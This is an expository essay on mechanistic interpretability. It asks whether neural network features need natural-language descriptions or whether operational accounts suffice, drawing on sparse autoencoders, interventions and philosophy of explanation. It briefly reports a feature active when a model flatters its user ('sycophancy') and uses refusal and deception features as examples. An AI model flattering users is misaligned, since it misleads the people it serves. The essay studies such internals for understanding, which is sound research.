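# Must explanations of neural network features be put into words, or is it enough to specify what the features do?

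## What a feature is and what would count as explaining it

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. People design the training procedure, which adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs are good, but nobody writes the steps that the finished network performs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps by examining the network's internal computations. Most of their recent work concerns large language models, which take in text and predict what comes next. They usually analyze a network in terms of features, which are quantities inside it that rise on some inputs and change some outputs. They commonly attach a short English phrase to each feature they find. They disagree about whether a feature counts as explained without such a phrase, partly because they use the word "feature"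 in several senses.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token's position. This list is called an activation, though the term is also used loosely for a single number in the list. In many layers, each number is the output of a simple unit called a neuron.

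*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one recognisable thing, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some real neurons do behave like this, but they seem to be rare in large language models. A typical neuron in these models is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

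One explanation is that the network stores its features along directions. A direction is a fixed proportion in which the activation's numbers change together, and a feature's strength is how far the activation reaches along its direction. A list of *n* numbers has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore hold more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks that had to represent five features with two numbers. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in opposing pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The drawback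 is interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Rarely active features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more features often outweighs the interference. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over to large networks, but the idea of features as overlapping directions has guided most of the work since.

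### Splitting an activation into features

If features lie along overlapping directions, someone has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder reads off the strength of each feature *i* from the activation *h*:

$$z_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

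Here *wᵢ* is a list of weights as long as the activation, the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results", and *bᵢ* is an adjustable offset. Anything below zero becomes zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then adds the features back together, each along its own direction *dᵢ*:

$$\hat{h} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training method, which minimises the squared difference between the activation *h* and its reconstruction, plus a constant times the sum of the feature strengths. The second term penalises strong features and makes the code sparse, with most features at zero on any given token.

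Suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three features, each with an offset of zero and the same direction for reading and for adding back. A weekday feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a legal-text feature has (0.8, −0.6) and a computer-code feature has (−1, 0). At the word "Tuesday" in a court notice, the activation is (11, −2). The weekday feature's value is 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × (−2) = 5, and the legal feature's is 0.8 × 11 + (−0.6) × (−2) = 10. The code feature comes out at −11, which becomes 0. Adding back gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3, 4) + (8, −6) = (11, −2), the original activation. An observer could have learned very little from the second neuron's value of −2, since it is the sum of 4 from the weekday feature and −6 from the legal feature.

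Overlapping features interfere with each other when they are active together. Suppose "Tuesday" appears in a code comment, with the weekday and code features both present at strength 5. The activation is then (−2, 4), and the encoder computes a strength of 2 for the weekday feature instead of 5.

A sparse autoencoder produces only numbered directions and strengths, without any words. The name "weekday feature" above is for the reader's convenience. The labels come afterwards, usually from another language model that proposes a phrase based on the passages where a feature is strongest.

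### Changing a feature by hand

Observing when a feature is active shows what it correlates with. To find out what the feature does, researchers intervene. They set an internal value, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the output with the output without the change.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a feature to zero. In the court notice, ablating the weekday feature removes its contribution of (3, 4) and leaves (8, −6), which contains only the legal feature. If the network was about to write "morning" after "Tuesday" and ablation stops it, the feature affected that output. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation to change the network's behaviour. Adding ten more units of the weekday direction turns (11, −2) into (17, 6), and the experimenter checks which words become more likely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish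 interventions that fix a value outright, such as ablation or copying in a value from another input, from those that modify the existing value, such as steering or scaling.

They also distinguish the conclusions that each kind of evidence supports. If a direction correlates with refusals to answer harmful requests, an observer may conclude that refusal can be read from that layer. Producing refusals by pushing along the direction supports a stronger conclusion, but only for the conditions tested, and it does not establish that this direction is *the* refusal mechanism.

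### One feature, two accounts

The weekday feature can be described verbally, by the phrase "days of the week", or operationally, by facts such as the following. Its strength is 0.6 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.8 times the second's, or zero if that sum is negative. Across a million tokens of test text, its strength exceeds 2 on the seven English day names and their abbreviations, except where "Friday" is a surname, and almost nowhere else. Adding ten units to its strength raises the probability of "morning", "evening" and "at" as the next token, and ablating the feature lowers it.

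The phrase is short and relies on what the reader already knows. Someone who has only the phrase will guess that the feature also responds to the Spanish "martes", and may be wrong. The specification gives no value for "martes" until somebody runs the network on it, and then it gives an exact number. It also includes the exception for surnames, which the phrase misses. In a case this simple, a person would want both and could easily translate between them. The dispute is about features for which that translation is difficult or perhaps impossible.

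Operational accounts most commonly characterise a feature by what activates it, but some characterise it by what it causes. Neuroscientists have long distinguished a unit's receptive field, which is how the input drives it, from its projective field, which is how it drives the output. According to *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), most interpretability methods look only at activations and so capture only the receptive side.

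What activates a feature can differ a good deal from what the feature promotes in the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model's output drift towards war. Studying only the inputs would suggest that the feature is about commerce, and studying only the outputs that it is about armed conflict. By studying both, Gur-Arieh and colleagues could see that it promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

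A feature's effect can also vary with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature may be reliably active whenever a model copies text from its prompt, but ablating it may disturb different output words depending on how the prompt is built and which token the model is copying. A list of the outputs such a feature raises would have to specify the context for each one.

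A more demanding account describes a feature by its whole place in the computation: which earlier quantities produce it, by what rule, and which later ones depend on it. Some quantities are hard to understand any other way. For example, a program that repeats an operation six times needs a counter, and the counter's value matches no property of the input and no word of the output, though its job is clear to anyone who can see the loop. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) sets a strict standard for such accounts, under which each pathway through the network should receive a score, the scores should add up to a neuron's full effect, and the neurons' effects should add up to the output. The paper also argues that interventions fall short of this standard because they compare the original network with an altered one, and so do not explain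 how a unit acts in the unaltered network. That objection has some force, but it counts more against treating ablation and steering as a complete account than against using them as tests.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest level is the claim that the activation carries some information about the feature. The next four claims are that a decoder of a stated type can read the feature accurately, that its exact direction is known, that the rebuilt activation can replace the original without changing the model's behaviour, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, the account predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it. No level requires naming the feature. They also warn that the network might not use a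 feature that words describe well, so a good description does not by itself move a claim up the scale.

### What researchers mean by "feature"

Definitions of "feature" differ on whether a feature must be something people can understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions "corresponding to interpretable concepts". Under this definition, a direction that no person can make sense of is not a feature, so the question of whether features can be explained without words hardly arises.

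Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties of the input that people can understand, but they held back. If AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, had discovered an important chemical structure, people might not understand that structure at first, yet it would be odd to deny that the network had a feature for it. They were also dissatisfied with counting any function of the input as a feature, because "cat" and "car" look like features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. They settled, loosely, on properties of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, and thought it unwise to commit to any definition too early.

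Joshi and colleagues separate the two matters more fully. They treat a feature as a subspace, meaning a direction or a set of directions, and whether it means anything to a person as a separate empirical question. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) likewise uses the word for a unit in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary and leaves open how such units relate to human concepts.

Both tendencies can appear in a single work. Barez and colleagues write that a feature is any representation corresponding to a human-interpretable concept. But a page earlier they define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description", and they treat human interpretability as a property that only some concepts have. Taken strictly, the two statements imply that concepts humans can't interpret have no corresponding features. Their formal definition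 is broader, requiring only that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and help cause its expression.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) identifies a philosophical source for some of the confusion. Researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. An experimenter can locate, measure and ablate a vehicle without having determined its content. Philosophers have long debated what fixes content, and the candidates Williams and colleagues list include a vehicle's relations to inputs, to behavioural outputs and to other vehicles. These closely resemble the three kinds of operational account. Someone who thinks content consists entirely of such relations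 will expect a full operational account to be a complete explanation, whereas someone who thinks content must be statable will expect the explanation to include a sentence stating it.

### The question

A feature can be defined as a quantity that a network computes, usually the strength of activation along one direction, and that researchers treat as a unit of explanation, whether or not anyone can name it. This definition leaves open whether an explanation must be put into words, since someone who accepts it can still say that an unnamed feature is real but unexplained.

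"Verbal" here means in natural language. An equation, a computer program or a table of measured effects counts as operational. So does a list of the tokens on which a feature is active, because it only records measurements, even though it consists of words. "Days of the week" is a verbal description because it describes what the tokens have in common.

Suppose a researcher can compute a feature's strength on any input, can predict what happens when that strength changes, and knows which parts of the network produce and use the feature, but has no natural-language description of it. Has the researcher explained the feature? One answer is no, because explaining something means putting it in words a person can understand. The opposite answer is yes, because this account of what the feature does is already the explanation, and a verbal description adds at most a convenient label. Others hold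 that words matter but the existing ones are too few, so people will have to make new words for what networks compute.

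## The view that an explanation must be put into words

Researchers seldom defend this view, but many work as if it were true. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) write that training a sparse autoencoder yields numerous features, "each of which needs a natural language interpretation". They don't argue for this, because they set out to solve a problem of scale. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. Their software records where each feature is active across ten million tokens of text, then shows a language model 40 short passages that activate it, and the model proposes a phrase to fit them. To score the phrase, another language model tries to use it to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. Phrases for a million features would cost about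 $200.

Paulo and colleagues accept that some features may have no simple interpretation. They expect the software to produce a phrase for those features anyway, and the phrase to score badly. A feature that nobody can describe therefore counts as a failure, even if somebody knows exactly how it behaves. They also found a feature that is hard to describe by the text that activates it but easy to describe by its effect, which is to make the model write words associated with reputation. They call this an output feature, which they define as one whose effect is easy to explain in natural language, so they still want a verbal explanation when they describe a feature by its effect.

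Philosophers have supplied the premises for at least four arguments in favor of putting explanations into words. These arguments concern the form of explanations, the content of features, the prediction of new cases and the need for criticism.

### Explanations as arguments

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then rises. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, and the tube expands and leaves more room inside. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than the glass. Some statements in this explanation describe particular conditions, such as that the tube is glass and the water is hot. Others state general laws about how glass and mercury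 expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the mercury will first drop and then rise.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the explaining statements. Those statements must include general laws that the deduction needs. They must also be testable by experiment or observation, and true. For Hempel and Oppenheim, the thing explained is strictly a sentence too, because the conclusion of the argument is the description of the event, not the event itself.

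On this model, an explanation is an argument, and an argument consists of sentences, so a person with no sentences about a feature has no explanation of it. In the thermometer example, someone who had watched a hundred thermometers could predict the dip without knowing why it happens. The statement that the glass expands first gives the reason, and anyone can test that statement separately, for instance with a tube made of a material that hardly expands.

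But the sentences need not be in a natural language. Hempel and Oppenheim's examples include Newton's laws, and they develop their more technical results in a formal language of logic. An operational account of the weekday feature can meet all four of their conditions. If the law is that adding ten units to the feature's strength raises the probability that the model writes "morning" next, and an experimenter adds ten units, it follows that the probability goes up. (The equation for computing the feature's strength could not serve as the law, because it only defines the strength, and no testable prediction follows from it.) Hempel and Oppenheim explain a law by deducing it from a more general one, as physicists deduce Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth. In a network, the more general statements would concern the weights of later layers,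 and they would also be mathematical.

A label does worse by the same standard, because "days of the week" is not a sentence and nothing follows from it. Hempel and Oppenheim write that explanatory power "never resides in a concept, but always in the general laws" that employ it. The label can explain something only if it is turned into a generalisation, such as "the feature is active on words for days of the week". If the feature is inactive on the Spanish word "martes" (Tuesday), that generalisation is false and explains nothing until someone narrows it.

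They also deny that an explanation has to make its subject familiar. Falling objects are more familiar than the law of gravitation that explains them, and many people find relativity much stranger than the phenomena it explains. Familiarity is not enough either. Some biologists explained living things by an "entelechy", or vital force. The idea was comfortable, but it came with no way to test for the force and no laws about its strength. A gravitational field is just as invisible, but physicists can test for it and calculate its effects. A feature labelled "deception" could be like the entelechy or like the gravitational field, depending on whether anyone has tested generalisations about it.

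### Diagrams and simulations

In *Explanation* (2005), Bechtel and Abrahamsen denied that explanations have to consist of sentences. They were writing about the life sciences, where researchers rarely appeal to laws. They searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that mentioned both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none that mentioned both "law" and "protein synthesis". A mechanistic explanation shows which parts a mechanism has, what each part does and how their organisation produces the result. Biologists often show this with a diagram.

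One of Bechtel and Abrahamsen's diagrams shows how feedback limits waste when cells extract energy from sugar. A compound called phosphoenolpyruvate turns into pyruvate, which turns into acetyl-CoA, which feeds a further series of reactions called the Krebs cycle. If the cell makes more acetyl-CoA than the cycle can use, the surplus inhibits pyruvate kinase, the enzyme that catalyzes the first step, and production slows. Solid arrows stand for the reactions and a dotted arrow for the feedback. Readers work out the slowdown by imagining the reactions running and following the effects around the loop, rather than by deducing it from a law.

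People can do this only with fairly simple systems. Bechtel and Abrahamsen cite experiments by the psychologist Mary Hegarty in which participants solved problems about pulleys. The participants worked out the motion of one pulley at a time, although the pulleys all move together, and found it much harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. For systems with many interacting parts, scientists build scale models, solve equations or run computer simulations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude that a linguistic description of a mechanism is possible but "not privileged".

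Someone who thinks explanations must be put into words can fairly reply that the feedback loop fits into a few sentences, as the description above shows, and that a dotted arrow means inhibition only to a reader who has learned the convention. Bechtel and Abrahamsen themselves cite Herbert Simon and Jill Larkin's finding that a diagram and a text can contain the same information but differ in how easily people search it and draw inferences from it. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, goes further and treats every explanation as a structured set of propositions, or claims that can be true or false. He points out that sentences can express even a table of statistics or a causal graph.

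This reading preserves the premise that explanations consist of sentences, but makes it much less useful to anyone who wants verbal descriptions. If a causal graph counts as a set of sentences, so does a table showing how ablating each feature changes a model's output. Read this generously, Hempel and Oppenheim's model requires researchers to state their explanations, but lets them do so entirely in numbers.

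Bechtel and Abrahamsen do impose a different limit on operational accounts. They insist that a mechanism in nature explains nothing by itself, because people explain a mechanism by using representations of it. By the same reasoning, a perfect copy of a network's weights only duplicates the mechanism. Someone who has the copy can run it on any input but still has to produce an account that a person can reason with.

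### Saying what a feature represents

Another argument begins with Williams and colleagues' point that explaining a network's behaviour by its features means explaining it by representations, which are internal components whose function is to carry information about something outside the system. What a component represents should help explain why it affects other components as it does. For example, "Direction 4,012 was active, so the model wrote 'morning'" gives a cause and an effect, while "The model represented the day as a Tuesday, so it wrote 'morning'" also indicates why that cause should have that effect. If features explain behaviour through what they represent, an explanation is incomplete until someone says what they represent, which seems to require words.

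Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an interpreter needs more than labels and must identify whole propositions and the system's attitude to each one. A label usually names a concept, and the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Attitudes matter because a system that represents a war as having happened is very different from one that has the war as its goal, although both involve the same proposition. Philosophers call states such as believing that something is the case, or wanting it to be, propositional attitudes, and Chalmers calls the search for them in AI systems propositional interpretability.

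The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls a thought log, a running list of a system's propositional attitudes. A log for a chess player might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers finds a similar format in the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined having to work out the beliefs and desires of a man named Karl from all the physical facts about him. In Lewis's format, each entry gives the strength of a belief or desire at a particular time and uses a sentence, either in Karl's language or in ours, to specify what is believed or desired.

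By that standard, most feature labels are fragments. A sparse autoencoder might yield a log of the concepts active at each token, but it could not have a separate feature for every proposition, so concepts such as *Australia* and *hot* would somehow have to combine into *Australia is hot*. Chalmers describes how Feng and colleagues tried to detect such combinations. They trained one classifier to read people's names from a network's activations and another to read countries, then used a further method to determine which name the network had bound to which country. The results were propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This worked in a small artificial world with relations that the experimenters had chosen beforehand, and Chalmers thinks there is a long way to go. Anyone who accepts the argument from representation should conclude that much would remain unexplained even if every feature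 had a good label.

One weakness of the argument is that it assumes every feature represents something. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in one of their models that is active when the model flatters its user, and they labelled it "sycophancy". But as Chalmers observes, people can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The feature may mark a disposition to behave in a certain way, even if the system contains no proposition about sycophancy. In that case, the feature has no content that a correct account of when it is active and what it does could leave out.

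A second weakness is the assumption that stating a content requires words. Chalmers allows for contents that resemble maps more than sentences, such as a mouse's representation of the places around it. A theorist might specify these as spatial structures or as sets of possible situations. He also allows for propositions that human language cannot express, which would need new notation. He suggests that a mathematical specification might partly convey the content of a perception of red. A network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello provides a simple example. They could read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces, and when they changed that internal record, the network's moves fit the altered board. A drawing of the board would specify what the network represents at least as well as 64 sentences, one for each square.

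This argument also relies on operational facts more than it first appears to. According to Chalmers, most theories of what determines what a state represents appeal to the information the state carries, the way the system uses it, or both. With a complete theory and complete knowledge of a network and its surroundings, someone could in principle calculate what the network represents. A sufficiently full operational account would then contain the evidence for every true statement about content, but not the statements themselves, and nobody yet has the theory needed to derive them.

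Chalmers grants that an account of the algorithm may also explain a system's behaviour in principle and will often predict it better. But he objects that people may be unable to follow such an account, that it does not give the system's reasons for acting, and that it may miss generalisations. Only the objection about reasons depends on content, and the other two do not apply to an algorithm that is short and general.

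### Predictions about untested cases

The worry about missed generalisations leads to a more practical argument for words. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone with the same information could have predicted the event beforehand. On this argument, an account of a feature without words falls short as an explanation, because a table of measurements covers only the measured cases, whereas a verbal description lets readers use what they know about its subject to predict cases that nobody has tried.

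Chalmers discusses an experiment that shows how a verbal description of a model can lead to both correct and incorrect predictions. Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". A reader told that the model now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome will expect it to send tourists there, and it did advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. The reader will also expect it to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but it did not. Nothing in the description indicated that the second prediction was less reliable, so the researchers had to test the model to find out.

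Even so, a source of hypotheses that are often right is worth having, and an exact operational account can be a poor one. A reader can easily predict from the phrase how the weekday feature will respond to "martes", though the prediction may be wrong, whereas making a prediction from the formula requires running the network.

However, the contrast is between generalisations and lists of cases, and not all generalisations are verbal. Galileo's law gives the distance an object falls in any length of time, including times nobody has measured, and it does not rely on a rich concept of falling. If researchers find an equally general formula for when a feature is active in terms of the input, they can make predictions without a phrase. If they have no such formula, a phrase may be the best available means of prediction. How much prediction depends on words therefore varies with what researchers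 have discovered about a feature, so prediction cannot support a rule that every feature needs a verbal explanation.

### Explanations that others can challenge

Science is a public activity, and an insight that stays in one researcher's head does other people little good. People who did not run an experiment have to be able to dispute its interpretation. They can dispute only what someone has made explicit, and people usually make a claim explicit by putting it into words. According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, people may be able to interact with an object or predict its behaviour without being able to make their knowledge explicit, but scientific understanding also requires the ability to explain, which means communicating what one understands.

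Peter Lipton's *Understanding Without Explanation* (2009) contains the best-known challenge to the idea that understanding has to be explicit. Lipton's example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Viewed from the earth, a planet sometimes appears to stop and move backwards against the stars. Someone who turns the orrery's handle can see how the motions of the earth and the planet produce this appearance, yet may be unable to say what they have learned. A second example is closer to interpretability research. A scientist who has become expert at operating a complicated machine may know a great deal about what causes what inside it without being able to state it. A researcher is in much the same position if, after steering a feature on hundreds of prompts, they can tell what it will do next but cannot say what it represents.

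Lipton's position gives opponents of the verbal view less support than these examples suggest. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, quotes him as holding that an explanation requires "an explicit representation", so there can be tacit understanding but not tacit explanation. (Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its possessor cannot put into words.) On Lipton's account, the expert operator understands the machine but has no explanation of it. A defender of the verbal view can accept this account and say that the researcher understands the feature but has not yet explained it.

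Strevens rejects Lipton's separation of understanding from explanation. He holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. In his view, the person with the orrery does grasp an explanation, even though someone else would have to put it into words. Strevens also distinguishes grasping an explanation from merely knowing it. A student may learn from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion but have no idea how. The student then knows the explanation without understanding why the planets move as they do. Similarly, a reader who learns from a database that a feature is "about reputation" may know this without understanding the feature.

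To examine what words add to an explanation, Khalifa imagines Dan, who knows that flipping a switch starts an oscillator but has no words for either, and Emily, who knows the same thing and can say it. If explaining takes words, Emily also knows that a certain sentence describes this causal connection. Khalifa counts this as a gain in understanding, and compares the case to students who complain, often unconvincingly, that their essays do not reflect how much they understand. But the extra fact Emily knows is about English, and she knows no more about the oscillator than Dan does.

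Khalifa's other option is more persuasive. A third person, Fred, is mute and describes the oscillator in sign language, and nobody would deny that Fred has explained it. If Dan demonstrates the switch to people who share enough conventions with him to understand what he means, he seems to have explained it too. Khalifa concludes that any system of symbols that can communicate causal information seems good enough for explaining. Equations and computer code with agreed meanings meet that standard.

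Other philosophers tie understanding to what people can do. Christoph Kelp distinguishes "explanationists", for whom understanding is essentially knowledge of correct explanations, from "manipulationists", for whom it involves an ability. Henk de Regt, who belongs to the second group, identifies understanding in *Scientific understanding truth or dare* with the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory has to be intelligible to the people who use it. According to his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. Which theories are intelligible depends on the scientists and can change over time, as de Regt and Dieks (2005) had argued in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*.

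De Regt's test does not require words, since a physicist can pass it with an equation or a sketch. But some operational accounts would have difficulty passing it. A specification of a feature that fills thousands of pages may be correct in every detail and still give nobody a sense of what the feature will do on a new prompt. If a short phrase would provide that sense, it would improve understanding without making the specification more accurate. Researchers who became so used to the mathematics that they no longer needed the phrase would pass the test equally well.

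Strevens accepts that understanding a theory may be a matter of ability, but holds that understanding why something happens requires a correct explanation. Phlogiston theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Historians of chemistry understand the theory in the sense that they can use it to construct explanations. The chemists who believed it could do the same, but they did not understand why things burn, because the theory is false. Similarly, being able to use an account of a feature does not show that the account is correct. Strevens also thinks it is too demanding to require people to construct the explanation themselves, since many people understand the tides but can't derive them from gravitational physics.

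For public challenge, the point on which Khalifa presses Lipton matters more than the disagreement between Strevens and de Regt. Critics cannot examine a private skill, but they can examine a published equation with the code and data to run it, often in more detail than they could a phrase. Suppose one group reports that ablating a feature lowers the probability of "morning" by a stated amount on a stated set of prompts. Another group can repeat the ablation and show if the figure is wrong. If the first group had reported only that the feature is "about time", the two groups could argue indefinitely over whether a surprising result counted against it. The need for criticism supports explicit claims in a shared language, and claims in an exact language are easier to criticize.

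### A phrase for each feature

Explanations seem to need some words. A reader of an equation has to know what its symbols stand for, and a reader of an ablation table has to know which model the experimenters used and what they did to it. Even Bechtel and Abrahamsen's diagrams have labels and captions. Every compound in the acetyl-CoA diagram is labeled with its name, which might seem like a precedent for naming every feature.

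But such a name only has to identify the right part, because the arrows show what the part does. A number can identify a feature equally well. Paulo and colleagues identify their "reputation" feature as number 157 in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9b, a language model from Google. Anyone with the same dictionary can find feature 157 and repeat the intervention without knowing the label. Words are still needed to explain the numbering and the method, but the same explanation covers all 131,000 features.

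Another problem with requiring one phrase per feature is that the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary researchers choose to train. Williams and colleagues note that different choices split a network's activity into finer or coarser features, and that researchers have no principled way of telling which division is right. They suspect that no division may be uniquely correct, and that the best choice depends on the purpose. If so, a requirement to describe every feature would call for a different set of phrases after someone retrained the autoencoder at twice the size, even though the network had not changed.

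Only the argument from representation implies that researchers must specify something about particular features, and it applies when someone makes a claim about content. A researcher who reports that a feature represents the user's home town, or that a model is pursuing a certain goal, has to specify the town or the goal, usually in words and sometimes in a full sentence. Reporting that raising feature 157 makes certain listed tokens more likely involves no claim about content, and a researcher can explain that effect by tracing it through the later layers without deciding what the feature is about.

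## The view that saying what a feature does is enough

On the operational view, a researcher who can trace the effect of feature 157 through the later layers has explained the feature, whether or not anyone calls it "reputation". The view draws heavily on ideas from philosophy and physics. Its best evidence is a small network that learned to add, whose workings researchers can describe almost completely in a few equations.

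### Measurements, roles and interventions

The physicist Percy Bridgman held an extreme version of the idea. His laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and the existing gauges broke, so he had to find a new way to measure pressure before he could say what pressure he had reached. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he concluded in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, the length of a table is what one measures by laying a ruler along it, and the distance to the moon is what one calculates from the time light takes to get there and back. Bridgman admired Einstein for noticing that nobody had specified how to tell whether two distant events happen at the same time, and for supplying a procedure.

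The phrase "the strength of feature 157" passes Bridgman's test because anyone can use the encoder's formula to calculate the strength for any input. The phrase "the model's deception feature" doesn't pass until someone states how to check for deception.

Bridgman's slogan is too strong, though. If "length" means nothing beyond a certain procedure, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure measures length well. Likewise, if "deception" meant only a high value of some feature, no researcher could discover that the feature is a poor detector of deception. Critics also complained that the slogan would require a new concept for every new instrument. Bridgman later conceded that his statement was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A measuring procedure also isn't an explanation, just as using a thermometer to establish that a patient has a fever doesn't explain why the patient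 has it.

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, David Lewis (1970) defined the new terms in a scientific theory by what the things they name do, not by how people measure them. For example, a biologist might propose that certain cells secrete hormones of unknown composition that speed up or slow down certain reactions. Lewis's method defines the names of these hormones using only terms that people already understood. Each name refers to whatever substance has the origin and effects that the theory assigns to it.

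Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrated the method with a detective who reconstructs a murder for the guests at a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names used this way, but they learn what the names mean from the story, because X is whoever did the things it attributes to X. If they find out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things and that no other three people did, they must conclude that these are X, Y and Z. Lewis adds that the detective could have left out the names and begun "There exist three people such that...", and the story would have explained just as much.

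A researcher can describe a feature by what it does, without naming it. The description might say that the network contains a quantity that rises at the name of a day, and that raising this quantity makes "morning" more likely as the next word. "The weekday feature" is a convenient name for the quantity, but the claim is complete without it. Lewis's 1970 paper includes a similar example, in which a theory describes a machine's hidden states only by which inputs move it from one state to another and which outputs result. An engineer who later opens the machine can find out which arrangement of moving parts and currents plays each role.

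Lewis also held that if two different sets of people fit the detective's story equally well, "X" names nobody. Many accounts of features would not meet this condition. A researcher whose description fits two directions in a network equally well has not yet picked out a feature and needs to describe its role in more detail. The detective's story can contain a small error, such as saying that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37, and still identify the culprits, provided that nobody else fits it nearly as well.

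Lewis's method shows how to pick something out by its role, but he was not trying to say when describing a role explains anything. Woodward (1997) proposes that an explanation should show both that the event was to be expected and how it would have differed under other conditions. One of his examples is the formula for the strength of the electric field around a long charged wire. It gives the field that the wire actually produces and also shows that a wire with twice the charge would produce a field twice as strong. Woodward says such a formula answers "what if things had been different" questions. A researcher who can calculate how the probability of "morning" changes as the weekday feature's strength goes from 0 to 20 is answering such questions with numbers.

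Most philosophers who accept Woodward's approach would not count a few such answers as an account of how a network works, because the researcher knows the effect of the weekday feature but may have no idea what happens between the feature and the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, extend the approach from single effects to whole computations and give an exact condition for saying that a network carries out a particular algorithm.

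### Swapping values between two runs

The basic test is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the value of the component under study. The researcher then runs the network on a different input, the base, but sets that component to the recorded value and lets everything else run as usual. If the component carries the information the researcher thinks it does, the network should behave as if that information had come from the source.

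Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of prompts of the form "The year after Y is", where Y is a year. Suppose a language model completes such prompts perfectly, and someone claims that a certain neuron carries the year. To test this, an experimenter records the neuron's value while the model processes "The year after 2000 is" (the source), then inserts that value while the model processes "The year after 2023 is" (the base), which it normally completes with 2024. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that the rest of the model uses, even if the neuron is reliably active on years.

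In symbols, the claim is that the following equality holds for every base *b* and source *s* in the test set:

$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

Here *M(s)* is the model's complete state when it processes the source, *a* is the component, and *z* is the value of *a* in that state. On the left, the model processes the base with *a* held at *z*. The function *τ* extracts only the behaviour of interest from the model's state, which in the example is the predicted year.

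This test is harder to pass than ablation. Setting a neuron to zero may spoil the model's answer for many reasons, including general damage, but damage is very unlikely to produce exactly 2001. Huang and colleagues report the share of input pairs for which the equality holds, since few components pass every time. They regard a pass on one task as strong evidence for the claim. A failure on one task is weaker evidence against it, because the component might still pass on another, but confidence should fall as failures accumulate.

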